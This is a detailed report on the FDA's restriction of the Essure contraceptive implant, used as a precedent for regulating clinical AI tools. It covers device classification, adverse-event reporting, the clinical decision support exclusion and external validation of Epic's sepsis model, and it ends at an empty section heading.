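# Essure as a Precedent for Restricting and Withdrawing Clinical AI Tools

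## What happened to Essure and why it is compared with clinical AI

Essure was a permanent contraceptive implant for women, on sale in the United States from 2002 until the end of 2018. It consisted of two small coils of metal and fibre, and a clinician placed one in each fallopian tube without making an incision. After thousands of women complained of pain, bleeding and other problems, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ordered a study of the product and required a stronger warning on its label. In April 2018 it limited sales to providers who went through the risks with each patient. Three months later the manufacturer, the German company Bayer, announced that it would stop selling Essure in the United States.

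The FDA restricted Essure, but Bayer took it off the market. Later accounts often confuse these two decisions. The FDA never banned Essure, nor did it withdraw its approval, which would have meant formally revoking Bayer's permission to market the device. Nor was the restriction a recall, meaning the correction or removal of a marketed device that breaks the law or endangers health. KFF Health News' *Following Thousands Of Complaints From Women, FDA Puts Restrictions* reprinted the Associated Press headline of April 2018, "FDA Puts Restrictions On Birth Control Implant But No Recall". Bayer (2018) called the end of sales a business decision and maintained that the product's safety had not changed.

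### How the device worked

Each insert was a spring about 4 cm long. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002), which accompanied the approval, describes an inner coil of stainless steel, an outer coil of nitinol (an alloy of nickel and titanium) and polyester fibres wound in and around the inner coil. The clinician passed a hysteroscope, a thin viewing instrument, through the vagina and cervix into the uterus and used it to guide the insert to the start of the fallopian tube, usually the tube's narrowest point. Once released from its catheter, the outer coil widened from 0.8 mm to as much as 2 mm and gripped the wall of the tube.

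The coil held the insert in place and filled some of the space. The polyester fibres provoked chronic inflammation and scarring, and over about three months tissue grew into the coils and formed a lasting barrier that closed the tube. The woman needed another contraceptive until then. At three months she was supposed to have a test, in the early years an X-ray with contrast dye, to confirm that both inserts sat correctly and both tubes had closed. According to the FDA's *Essure Benefits and Risks*, about 8% of women who attempted the procedure could not rely on the device afterwards.

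Some women never had the test. Relias Media's *FDA Issues Restrictions for Sterilization Option* attributes this to cost, to insurers that paid for the insertion but not always for the follow-up, and to physicians who were too confident in their technique to check it. Protection against pregnancy therefore depended partly on clinics and insurers, over which the manufacturer had limited control.

The established alternative was laparoscopic tubal sterilisation, in which a surgeon guided by a camera works through small incisions in the abdomen to tie, clip or burn the tubes shut. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Grand rounds update hysteroscopic tubal sterilization* puts the rate of major complications for female sterilisation at 1% to 3.5%, and attributes most of them to general anaesthesia and to the instruments that pierce the abdominal wall. Essure required no such instruments, and usually no general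 anaesthesia, since most insertions took place in a doctor's office. Chene (2024) recalls in *Is there a future for hysteroscopic sterilisation?* that many gynaecologists expected methods of this kind to replace laparoscopy. After two rival products, Ovabloc and Adiana, left the market in 2009 and 2012, Essure was the only one of its type.

Essure was much harder to remove than to insert. A woman who regretted the choice, or who suspected that the coils were making her ill, could not simply stop using the device. Removal requires surgery, possibly under general anaesthesia, and the FDA's *Information for Patients and Health Care Providers* warns that the operation has its own risks.

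### From approval to the last returned unit

The main dates, most of them from the FDA's own timeline, are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2002 | The FDA approves Essure, a product of the Californian company Conceptus |
| June 2013 | Bayer acquires a majority of Conceptus in a $1.1 billion purchase |
| 24 September 2015 | An FDA advisory panel meets to discuss Essure's safety |
| 29 February 2016 | The FDA orders Bayer to run a new study and announces plans for a boxed warning and a patient checklist |
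| October–November 2016 | The FDA settles the wording, and the warning and checklist join the label |
| 9 April 2018 | The FDA restricts sale and distribution |
| 20 July 2018 | Bayer announces that it will end US sales |
| 31 December 2018 | US sales end |
| 31 December 2019 | Deadline for the return of all unused units to Bayer |

Essure drew little public controversy for more than a decade after its approval. That changed in 2013, when patients and a prominent activist began campaigning to have it taken off the market almost as soon as Bayer had bought Conceptus, MassDevice reported. The FDA responded that October that experience in ordinary use did not support the reports of extreme fatigue, depression and weight gain. In February 2015, a citizen petition formally requested that the FDA remove the device and alleged that the trial data behind the approval were unsound. Bayer denied the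 allegation. The advisory panel met seven months after the petition.

In early 2016 the FDA held that Essure suited most women who wanted permanent contraception but that some might be at risk of serious complications, including persistent pain, perforation of the uterus or tubes, and allergic reactions. That February it therefore announced a boxed warning, which is the most prominent warning a label can carry, a checklist of risks for doctor and patient to discuss and sign before the procedure, and a study to compare Essure with laparoscopic sterilisation. In 2018 the agency concluded that some women were still not hearing about the risks, and it made the checklist a condition of sale.

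The FDA restricted Essure about five years after the campaign began and 25 months after the study order. Providers could still implant Essure after Bayer decided to stop selling it, because they had up to a year to use each unit they bought. A woman could therefore have received the device in December 2019, some 20 months after the restriction. In 2020, Bayer told the FDA that every unused device it knew of had been returned.

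None of this affected the women who already had the implant. The Hospitalist, citing the FDA, reported an estimate of more than 750,000 users worldwide in 2018, while Chene puts the number of procedures at around 900,000. The FDA advises women who have had no trouble with the device to keep relying on it. Bayer still had to follow the women in its study, now for five years instead of three. Reports kept arriving, and the FDA had received 73,678 by the end of 2024.

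### Routes to market and reports of harm

A manufacturer can bring a device to the US market by three main routes, and the route largely determines how much evidence exists when sales begin.

Essure went through premarket approval (PMA), the FDA's strictest route to market. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, this route is reserved for Class III devices, the highest of three risk classes. These devices sustain life, are substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The applicant must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and approval works as a licence for that one product. Conceptus applied in April 2002, and the FDA approved Essure seven months later after an expedited review.

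In the second route, 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the predicate). A new clinical trial is often unnecessary. The last route, De Novo classification, is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate.

Nearly all medical AI reaches the market through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which are legally medical devices and use machine learning for part of their function. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, the physician Mesko counted 1,614 entries in September 2026: 1,553 by 510(k), 40 by De Novo and 21 by PMA. Only about one in 77 went through PMA, the kind of review Essure had. The true number of AI-enabled devices is higher, because the FDA compiles the list mainly by searching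 public summaries for AI-related terms. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list is not comprehensive.

The pattern continued in the second quarter of 2026, when 84 of 86 new authorisations were 510(k)s, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions. Twelve of the 84 were "Special" 510(k)s, a shorter form of submission for changes to a manufacturer's own device. These changes to already cleared products included new patient groups and new model outputs. Essure's coils, by contrast, did not change once they were in the body.

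After a device goes on sale, the FDA learns of problems partly through medical device reports. Each report describes a death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve a device. Manufacturers must by law file these reports, and patients and clinicians may file them voluntarily. The FDA publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

A report establishes only that somebody suspected a problem. The FDA's *Problems Reported with Essure* cautions that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, unverified or biased, that several may concern one event, and that the agency often cannot tell from a report whether the device was the cause. Reports also cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because MAUDE does not supply the number of people treated or uses made. Reports about clinical AI tools have the same limits.

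### What a clinical AI tool is

"Clinical AI tool" is a looser term than "AI-enabled device". It covers any machine-learning software that clinicians or patients use in care, including products that may not legally count as devices, such as some that draft a doctor's notes. Three examples show how much these tools differ in what they do and how they could hurt someone.

Sonio Detect is an image reader that uses machine learning to help analyse fetal ultrasound images. In June 2025 someone reported to the FDA that its algorithm was faulty and mislabelled body parts, according to Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The report to the FDA mentioned no injured patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, told Reuters that it did not indicate any safety issue. If an image reader is wrong, it harms patients through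 clinicians who believe its output, and the harm may surface weeks later as a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary test.

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during operations. In 2021 its supplier, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning that identifies anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. The device had then been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

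The jump from eight reports to a hundred is weak evidence that the AI caused harm. The second period is longer, nobody has published the number of operations in either period, and surgeons who have read about a product's new software may be quicker to report problems with it. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Bayer's critics and defenders had much the same argument over Essure.

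UpDoc is a language-model assistant for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients speak or type to it about their blood sugar and symptoms, and it tells them how to adjust their insulin under their doctor's plan. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA cleared UpDoc by 510(k) on 23 December 2025, in the same category as drug-dose calculators. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the main danger is that the model could extract the wrong facts from what a patient says and pass them to an algorithm that is itself sound.

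The company presents this product as the first cleared device with a patient-facing language model, but Mesko wrote in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised no device of that kind. The most likely explanation is that a search of the FDA's official list would miss the product because, as Innolitics points out, the public record of its clearance does not identify any underlying language model. Innolitics also left open whether the company's June 2026 announcement referred to the December clearance or to a later one. A regulator, hospital or patient who wanted to gather complaints about language models in medicine would have the same difficulty finding the devices that use them.

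### The question the comparison raises

The case for comparing Essure with clinical AI rests on similarities between the two situations, though Reuters does not mention Essure. In both, complaints about a widely used product accumulate in MAUDE, nobody can say with confidence what caused the injuries, and the company denies a link. The FDA then has to decide whether to wait, investigate, warn, restrict or remove. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on products from the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Essure alone attracted far more reports, and most of the 1,401 may have nothing to do with AI. With Essure, the FDA and Bayer took most of the available steps and left an unusually full public record of each.

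The rules for the newest products are also still undecided. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, and invited comments until 19 October on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Essure offers more than twenty years of evidence on what monitoring can and cannot achieve.

The comparison raises two questions. What did each step, from the collection of complaints to the end of sales, achieve for patients or for knowledge of the risks? And which of those steps depended on features that software lacks? A woman with Essure generally knew that she had it, the insert remained the same object years later, and clinics could return unused units. With clinical AI, a patient may never learn that an algorithm read her scan, and the version that read it may be gone by the time she complains.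 However, a hospital can switch off a program in an afternoon, without the surgery needed to remove Essure.

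## Checking what the law covers and what was known at authorisation

Essure's status as a medical device was undisputed, so federal law required its manufacturer to report injuries to the FDA and allowed the agency to order a study and restrict sales. Many clinical AI tools have no settled legal status. Before judging a complaint about one, a regulator or hospital has to establish whether the tool is legally a device, and then what its maker had shown by the time sales began. Without knowing what the maker had shown, nobody can tell whether a complaint describes a known risk, a new one or an illness the patient would have had anyway.

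### The device definition and the exclusion for decision support

American law defines a device largely by its intended use, and a device need not be a physical object. The clause that matters most for software, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, covers any product intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to treat, ease, cure or prevent disease. Another clause covers products intended to affect the structure or function of the body, such as the contraceptive Essure.

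Congress narrowed the definition in 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the device law and so excluded several kinds of software, among them some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians choose tests, diagnoses or treatments. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria for this exclusion. A program must meet all of them:

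1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient or carer.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

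The first two criteria divide data by type. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device.

The fourth criterion is likely to be the hardest for machine learning software to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, which data it used and which inputs the program needs. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which increases when people are in a hurry.

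Whether a program counts as a device can depend on its documentation. In one of the FDA's examples, a program analyses a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The decision is not urgent and the doctor has time to study the evidence, but the program is still a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data behind it or the variables that drove the recommendation. A maker that supplied those details could presumably sell much the same program without FDA review.

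Congress put two limits on the exclusion. Software that meets the legal test for Class III, Essure's class, stays a device even if it meets all four criteria. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring an excluded program back under the device law, after notice and a comment period, by finding that it is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". But that power is useful only once somebody has noticed the harm, and the makers of excluded software have no duty to report it to the FDA.

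The FDA has recently begun applying the criteria more leniently. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gives a risk score or probability of a condition as a device, MedTech Dive reported. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the 2022 approach imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency issued a revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The agency then replaced the revision with a version dated 29 January that contains a minor correction.

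The main change is that the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The FDA calls this policy enforcement discretion. One example is a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still intends to regulate the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The policy may change again, because AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

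### Where common tools fall

The table applies the 2026 guidance to some common kinds of tool. The entries for note-taking tools and chatbots are inferences, because the FDA gives no example of either.

| Tool | Likely status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Image reader that marks suspected tumours on a scan | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| Hospital's own model that warns of deterioration within hours | Device | It supports an urgent decision |
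| Hospital's own model that estimates risk over the next year from ordinary chart data | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | It gives a single, non-urgent prediction for a clinician to weigh |
| List of treatment options inside a records system | Not a device | Clinicians can check it against the guideline it uses |
| Sepsis alarm inside a records system | Device | It detects a life-threatening condition and calls for action |
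| Note-taking tool that only transcribes and summarises a visit | Probably not a device | It recommends nothing |
| General chatbot | Unclear, probably not a device | Its maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment |

The criteria concern what a program does, not who wrote it, so building its own model does not exempt a hospital from them. Whether the FDA should treat hospitals like commercial manufacturers is a separate question. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the law should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

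If a note-taking tool gains a feature that proposes a diagnosis from the conversation, it becomes decision support and has to meet the four criteria. The nearest case in the guidance is software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to revise. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for this software, so long as it works from the written findings and does not analyse the image itself.

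Chatbots are harder to classify. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so advice to patients cannot qualify, and the FDA lists a program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient as a device. But a product must first meet the definition of a device, and a company that sells a general-purpose assistant can argue that the assistant has no intended medical purpose, whatever people ask it. The argument weakens if the company advertises help with symptoms or test results. Two patients could therefore get the same bad advice from similar models, and only one of the makers might have a duty to tell the FDA.

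Software outside the definition of a device is exempt from both the premarket and the post-market requirements for devices, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. Its maker needs no authorisation before sale and does not have to report deaths, injuries or malfunctions to the FDA. The FDA also cannot use its device powers to order a study or restrict sales. Hospitals could still switch the software off and patients could still sue, but the FDA could not take the official steps it took over Essure. Enforcement discretion has much the same effect in practice, except that the FDA can end it by changing its own policy.

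### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic Systems spread to hospitals before anyone outside the company had tested it. Sepsis, a severe response to infection, kills nearly 270,000 people a year in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic sells the records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

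The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs ranging from 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

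In 2021 a University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its flags were correct. MedTech Dive later wrote that the tool had correctly predicted sepsis risk 63% of the time, which misreads the AUROC and overstates the result.

Part of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said that the company's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin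 toss when Michigan researchers gave it only data from before a patient's tests or treatment for sepsis. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected infection.

Michigan's result was in line with those from other hospitals. Patel and colleagues combined three studies covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below the range Epic reported. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not have known from Epic's figures, or even from another hospital's, how well the model would work on its own patients.

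Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The new version still produced many false alarms. Based on its rates at the University of Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, it would correctly flag about 800 patients with sepsis, miss about 540 and wrongly flag about 5,300 without it.

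Those figures may overstate the model's performance. The hospitals were already using the new alerts, which could prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a complete blood count, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

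The choice of sepsis definition also still matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which clinicians never saw the scores. Among the same 198,494 encounters, three standard definitions identified 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, and the AUROC varied from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the broadest definition it was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when only predictions from before a doctor's first order for lactic acid, a common sepsis test, were counted. The second version appears to add something to doctors' own suspicion, though less than the headline figure implies.

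The better second version of the software did not automatically replace the first. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Nobody has established whether either version saves lives, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test this.

The FDA's current guidance lists software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm as a device. Epic's model, as the hospitals in these studies used it, seems to fit that description, although the guidance names no products and is not binding. MedCity News (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have operated as general decision support without FDA review. The first version of Epic's model had been on sale for about four years when the FDA published its 2022 guidance on risk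 scores.

The FDA has reviewed some competing sepsis tools. It authorised one from Prenosis by the De Novo route. On 30 April 2026 it cleared one from Bayesian Health, nearly 14 months after receiving the application, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Suchi Saria, the company's founder, told MedCity News that the work with the FDA had included settling on a reliable definition of sepsis, testing the model across different hospitals, and assessing the risks of missed cases and of too many alerts. Academics found weaknesses in these same areas in the first version of Epic's tool after hospitals had begun to use it. The limits of Bayesian's evidence are also public. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* notes that the company has not validated the tool for children, women in labour, patients within 90 minutes of surgery or unstabilised trauma patients.

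### What Essure's trials measured

Essure had more evidence at authorisation than most AI tools have, but not the kind needed in the later dispute. Two trials supported the approval, and the FDA required the manufacturer to follow the women in them for five years. The FDA's *Essure Summary of Study Results extracted from PAS Study Status web page* gives the results (PAS stands for post-approval study).

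| | Phase II study | Pivotal trial |
|---|---|---|
| Women enrolled | 269 | 657 |
| Women who underwent placement | 227 | 518 |
| Sites | 5 | 13 |
| Comparison group | None | None |
| Followed up at five years | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| Pregnancies among women relying on Essure | 0 | 0 |

The FDA received the five-year results in April 2008, more than five years after it had approved Essure. The results confirmed that the device prevented pregnancy. This did not require a comparison group, because sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant often and at a well-known rate, so if several hundred women go for years without a pregnancy, the device is the obvious explanation.

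Pain is harder to attribute to Essure, because many women have back or pelvic pain without any implant. In the first year of the pivotal trial, investigators recorded back pain that they considered at least possibly related to Essure at a rate of 6.2 per 1,000 woman-months, or about seven reports per 100 women per year. They also recorded abdominal pain and pain during sex, each at less than half that rate. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show how many of these women would have had the same pain after laparoscopic sterilisation or without any procedure. It relied instead on the investigators' judgement, and a doctor examining one woman with back pain has little evidence for judging whether the device caused it.

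Some women who had Essure later had the device removed or had a hysterectomy, but some women who have never had an implant also need gynaecological surgery. Only a comparison with similar women who did not have Essure could show whether it led to more surgery. Surgery also affected which problems were found in the phase II study. Seven women, or 3% of those who underwent placement, were found to have a perforation. Doctors found one perforation after removing the device because of pain and another during a hysterectomy. A woman whose perforation was not revealed by an operation or scan might never have been counted.

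The trials were also too small to rule out rare complications. If none of the 745 women in the two trials had a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 of the estimated 750,000 women who used Essure. This calculation assumes that researchers followed every woman to the end, but by the fifth year they had lost track of about a quarter of the women in the phase II trial and nearly a fifth of those in the other trial. Women who had trouble with the device may have been more or less likely to stay in touch.

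Randomisation alone would not have solved this. Suppose 5% of women develop lasting pelvic pain after laparoscopic sterilisation and 7% after Essure. A trial with 500 women in each group would probably miss the difference, even though it would mean 15,000 more women in pain among 750,000 users. Detecting it would take several thousand participants. Regulators who accept a smaller trial before sale in effect leave such questions until after the device is on the market. The FDA did not order a study comparing Essure with laparoscopic sterilisation until 2016.

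The other study the FDA required at approval did not fill the gap. It tested whether newly trained doctors could place both inserts at the first attempt, and after exclusions they succeeded in 96.2% of 476 women. The manufacturer had planned to enrol 800 women, but the FDA accepted 514. Testing the training was sensible, but researchers did not follow the women afterwards, apart from some X-rays to investigate failed placements, so the study could not have detected chronic pain.

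### How much is known about AI-enabled devices

According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, updated on 4 September 2026, contains 1,614 devices, with the latest decision dated 29 June. The total through the end of 2025 was 1,451, so the first half of 2026 added about 160. The list lags behind the FDA's decisions because the agency adds a device only after publishing a summary of its decision. It also leaves out tools that never went through FDA review, however many hospitals use them.

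For a paper in *PLOS Digital Health*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results. Only three devices had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

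The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested. Manufacturers commonly test an image-reading device on stored scans for which experts have already settled the correct answer, and such a study need not appear in a trial registry. Companies also submit data to the FDA that they never publish, and a search by product name will miss some studies. Lunde's count is good evidence that public, prospective research on patient outcomes is rare, but much weaker evidence about how accurate the devices are.

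By this measure, Essure would have been among the best-studied products on the list. Its two prospective trials both measured pregnancy, the outcome its users cared about most, but they could not settle the complaints about pain. A trial can only help with later complaints if it measured the problem in question and included a suitable comparison.

### Whether a diagnostic aid needs less evidence

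Defenders of the present system can fairly reply that Essure is the wrong standard for most medical AI. A permanent implant exposes a healthy woman to risk for decades, whereas a program that measures a tumour or moves an urgent scan up the queue usually leaves the decision to a clinician and is easy to switch off. Testing it on stored images can reveal its error rate within weeks. Requiring a trial that measures deaths or readmissions for each such product would be expensive and might delay useful tools without making them noticeably safer.

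The FDA's risk classes already reflect this reasoning, and the agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI extends it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI developers, who would benefit from lighter requirements, but its members also include hospitals and employers that pay for health care. The principle is sound in any case, and would impose much stricter requirements on the insulin assistant UpDoc than on software that sharpens X-rays.

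The argument is weaker where it assumes that a clinician will catch the errors. The FDA itself is concerned about automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. A small risk per use can also add up. A tool that reads a million scans a year and causes one additional missed cancer per 10,000 scans would harm 100 patients, and no single hospital would be likely to notice.

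A lower standard of evidence can still require tests that are independent of the maker. The Michigan researchers found the faults in Epic's first model without a randomised trial, by comparing its scores with what happened to patients at one hospital, using data the hospital already held. For a low-risk diagnostic aid, independent tests of this kind at several hospitals before wide use, and a local test at each hospital that adopts it, seem a reasonable minimum. Trials of patient outcomes make more sense for tools that act with little supervision, or whose makers claim they save lives.

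Local tests also make complaints easier to interpret. If a hospital sets a sepsis model to catch 60% of cases, the model will miss 40% even when it works as intended. A nurse who reports one missed case has described a real failure of care, but not necessarily a software fault. A hospital must know its normal miss rate to tell whether the model has got worse.

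## Collecting complaints and seeing what is missed

A nurse who sees that a sepsis alarm has missed a patient may tell the ward manager, the software company or nobody. The FDA learns of the failure only if somebody passes the complaint on, and many of the people who witness such failures have no duty under federal law to report them.

### Who has to report

Reporting is voluntary for patients and individual clinicians but mandatory for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres for surgery, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out whom each must tell.

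| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer, on the same condition | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

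A manufacturer has only five working days to report an event if it requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. The 30-day period starts when any employee learns of the event, from any source.

The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) are broad. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. It counts if the device may have been a factor, even if the device did not break and was not the main cause. This includes injuries resulting from user error. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or to meet the product's specifications, which include every claim on its label.

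A manufacturer must evaluate every complaint, including spoken ones, but does not have to report them all. It can leave out an event if a doctor, nurse, engineer or other qualified person reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute, provided it keeps the reasoning on file. The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge whether its own product contributed. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the eCFR's online text of the rule, also requires the manufacturer to investigate each event it reports and obtain any details the original reporter left out.

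Doctors' offices, where most Essure insertions took place, are not user facilities. A gynaecologist who placed the coils in an office and saw the patient return in pain therefore had no duty to report it to anyone. A hospital that later removed the coils might have had to report the case to Bayer, but it had to report to the FDA only if the patient died.

Few reports came to the FDA directly from hospitals. In *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023) examined 4,994 reports from the first ten months of 2018 and found that 4,509 came from the manufacturer, 482 from volunteers and three from user facilities. Hospitals may still have followed the rules, because an injury that a hospital reports to the manufacturer reaches the FDA as a manufacturer's report. Only three records list a physician as the reporter, but most give the reporter's occupation as "other",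 which the database does not define.

For AI, the lack of a duty to report malfunctions is probably the larger gap. If a sepsis model fails to raise an alarm and a nurse catches the case in time, the hospital does not have to report the failure. The manufacturer might have to, but it may never hear of it. A family doctor who uses an AI tool in an ordinary office has no duty to report even a patient's death.

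### Essure's reports, year by year

The FDA had received 73,678 reports about Essure by the end of 2024. Subtracting its yearly totals for 2017 through 2024 leaves about 14,900 reports for the first 14 years.

| Period | Reports | Share citing litigation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2002 to 2016 | about 14,900 | no figure |
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% |
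| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% |
| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% |

About 40,900 reports about Essure, or 56% of the total, arrived after US sales ended in December 2018. Reports peaked in 2020, when clinics should no longer have had any units to implant. The yearly counts are therefore a poor measure of how much harm the device was causing at the time.

The counts reflect who was reporting and why. Between 2013 and 2015, most reports came voluntarily from women with the implant. From 2016 most came from Bayer, and by 2024 its share was 98%. A manufacturer must report what it learns from any source, including a lawsuit, so Bayer reported the claims of women who sued. The FDA warns that these reports may repeat information it already had.

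A late report can still describe a real injury. Half of the removal reports from 2017 and 2018 gave both the implantation and removal dates, and in those reports the average gap was about four and a half years. A woman who went to a lawyer after the removal might therefore appear in the database several years after she received the implant.

Many reports lacked the most useful details. Of the reports from those two years, 85% mentioned removal of the device, but two-thirds of these had no information on how the woman fared afterwards. Of the rest, 43% described a full recovery from the symptoms, 45% a partial one and 12% no improvement. Recovery after removal is only weak evidence that the device was responsible, since pain can also fade by itself or because a hysterectomy cured something else.

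The way reporters classify an event can also hide it. Congressman Mike Fitzpatrick, citing an analysis by the consultant Madris Tomes, claimed that MAUDE held more than 300 reports of fetal deaths, while the FDA had cited five. Bayer disputed the claims, according to RAPS's *Bayer Refutes Congressman's Claims on Essure Safety*. Later FDA figures suggest why the counts differed so much. Through 2024, reporters had marked 102 Essure reports as deaths, and only 25 of these involved a pregnancy loss. Reports of all types described 2,346 pregnancy losses, including 601 ectopic pregnancies and 282 elective terminations. A search for reports marked "death" would miss nearly all of them. The FDA cannot tell from the reports whether the device caused any of the losses.

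### How women with Essure found one another

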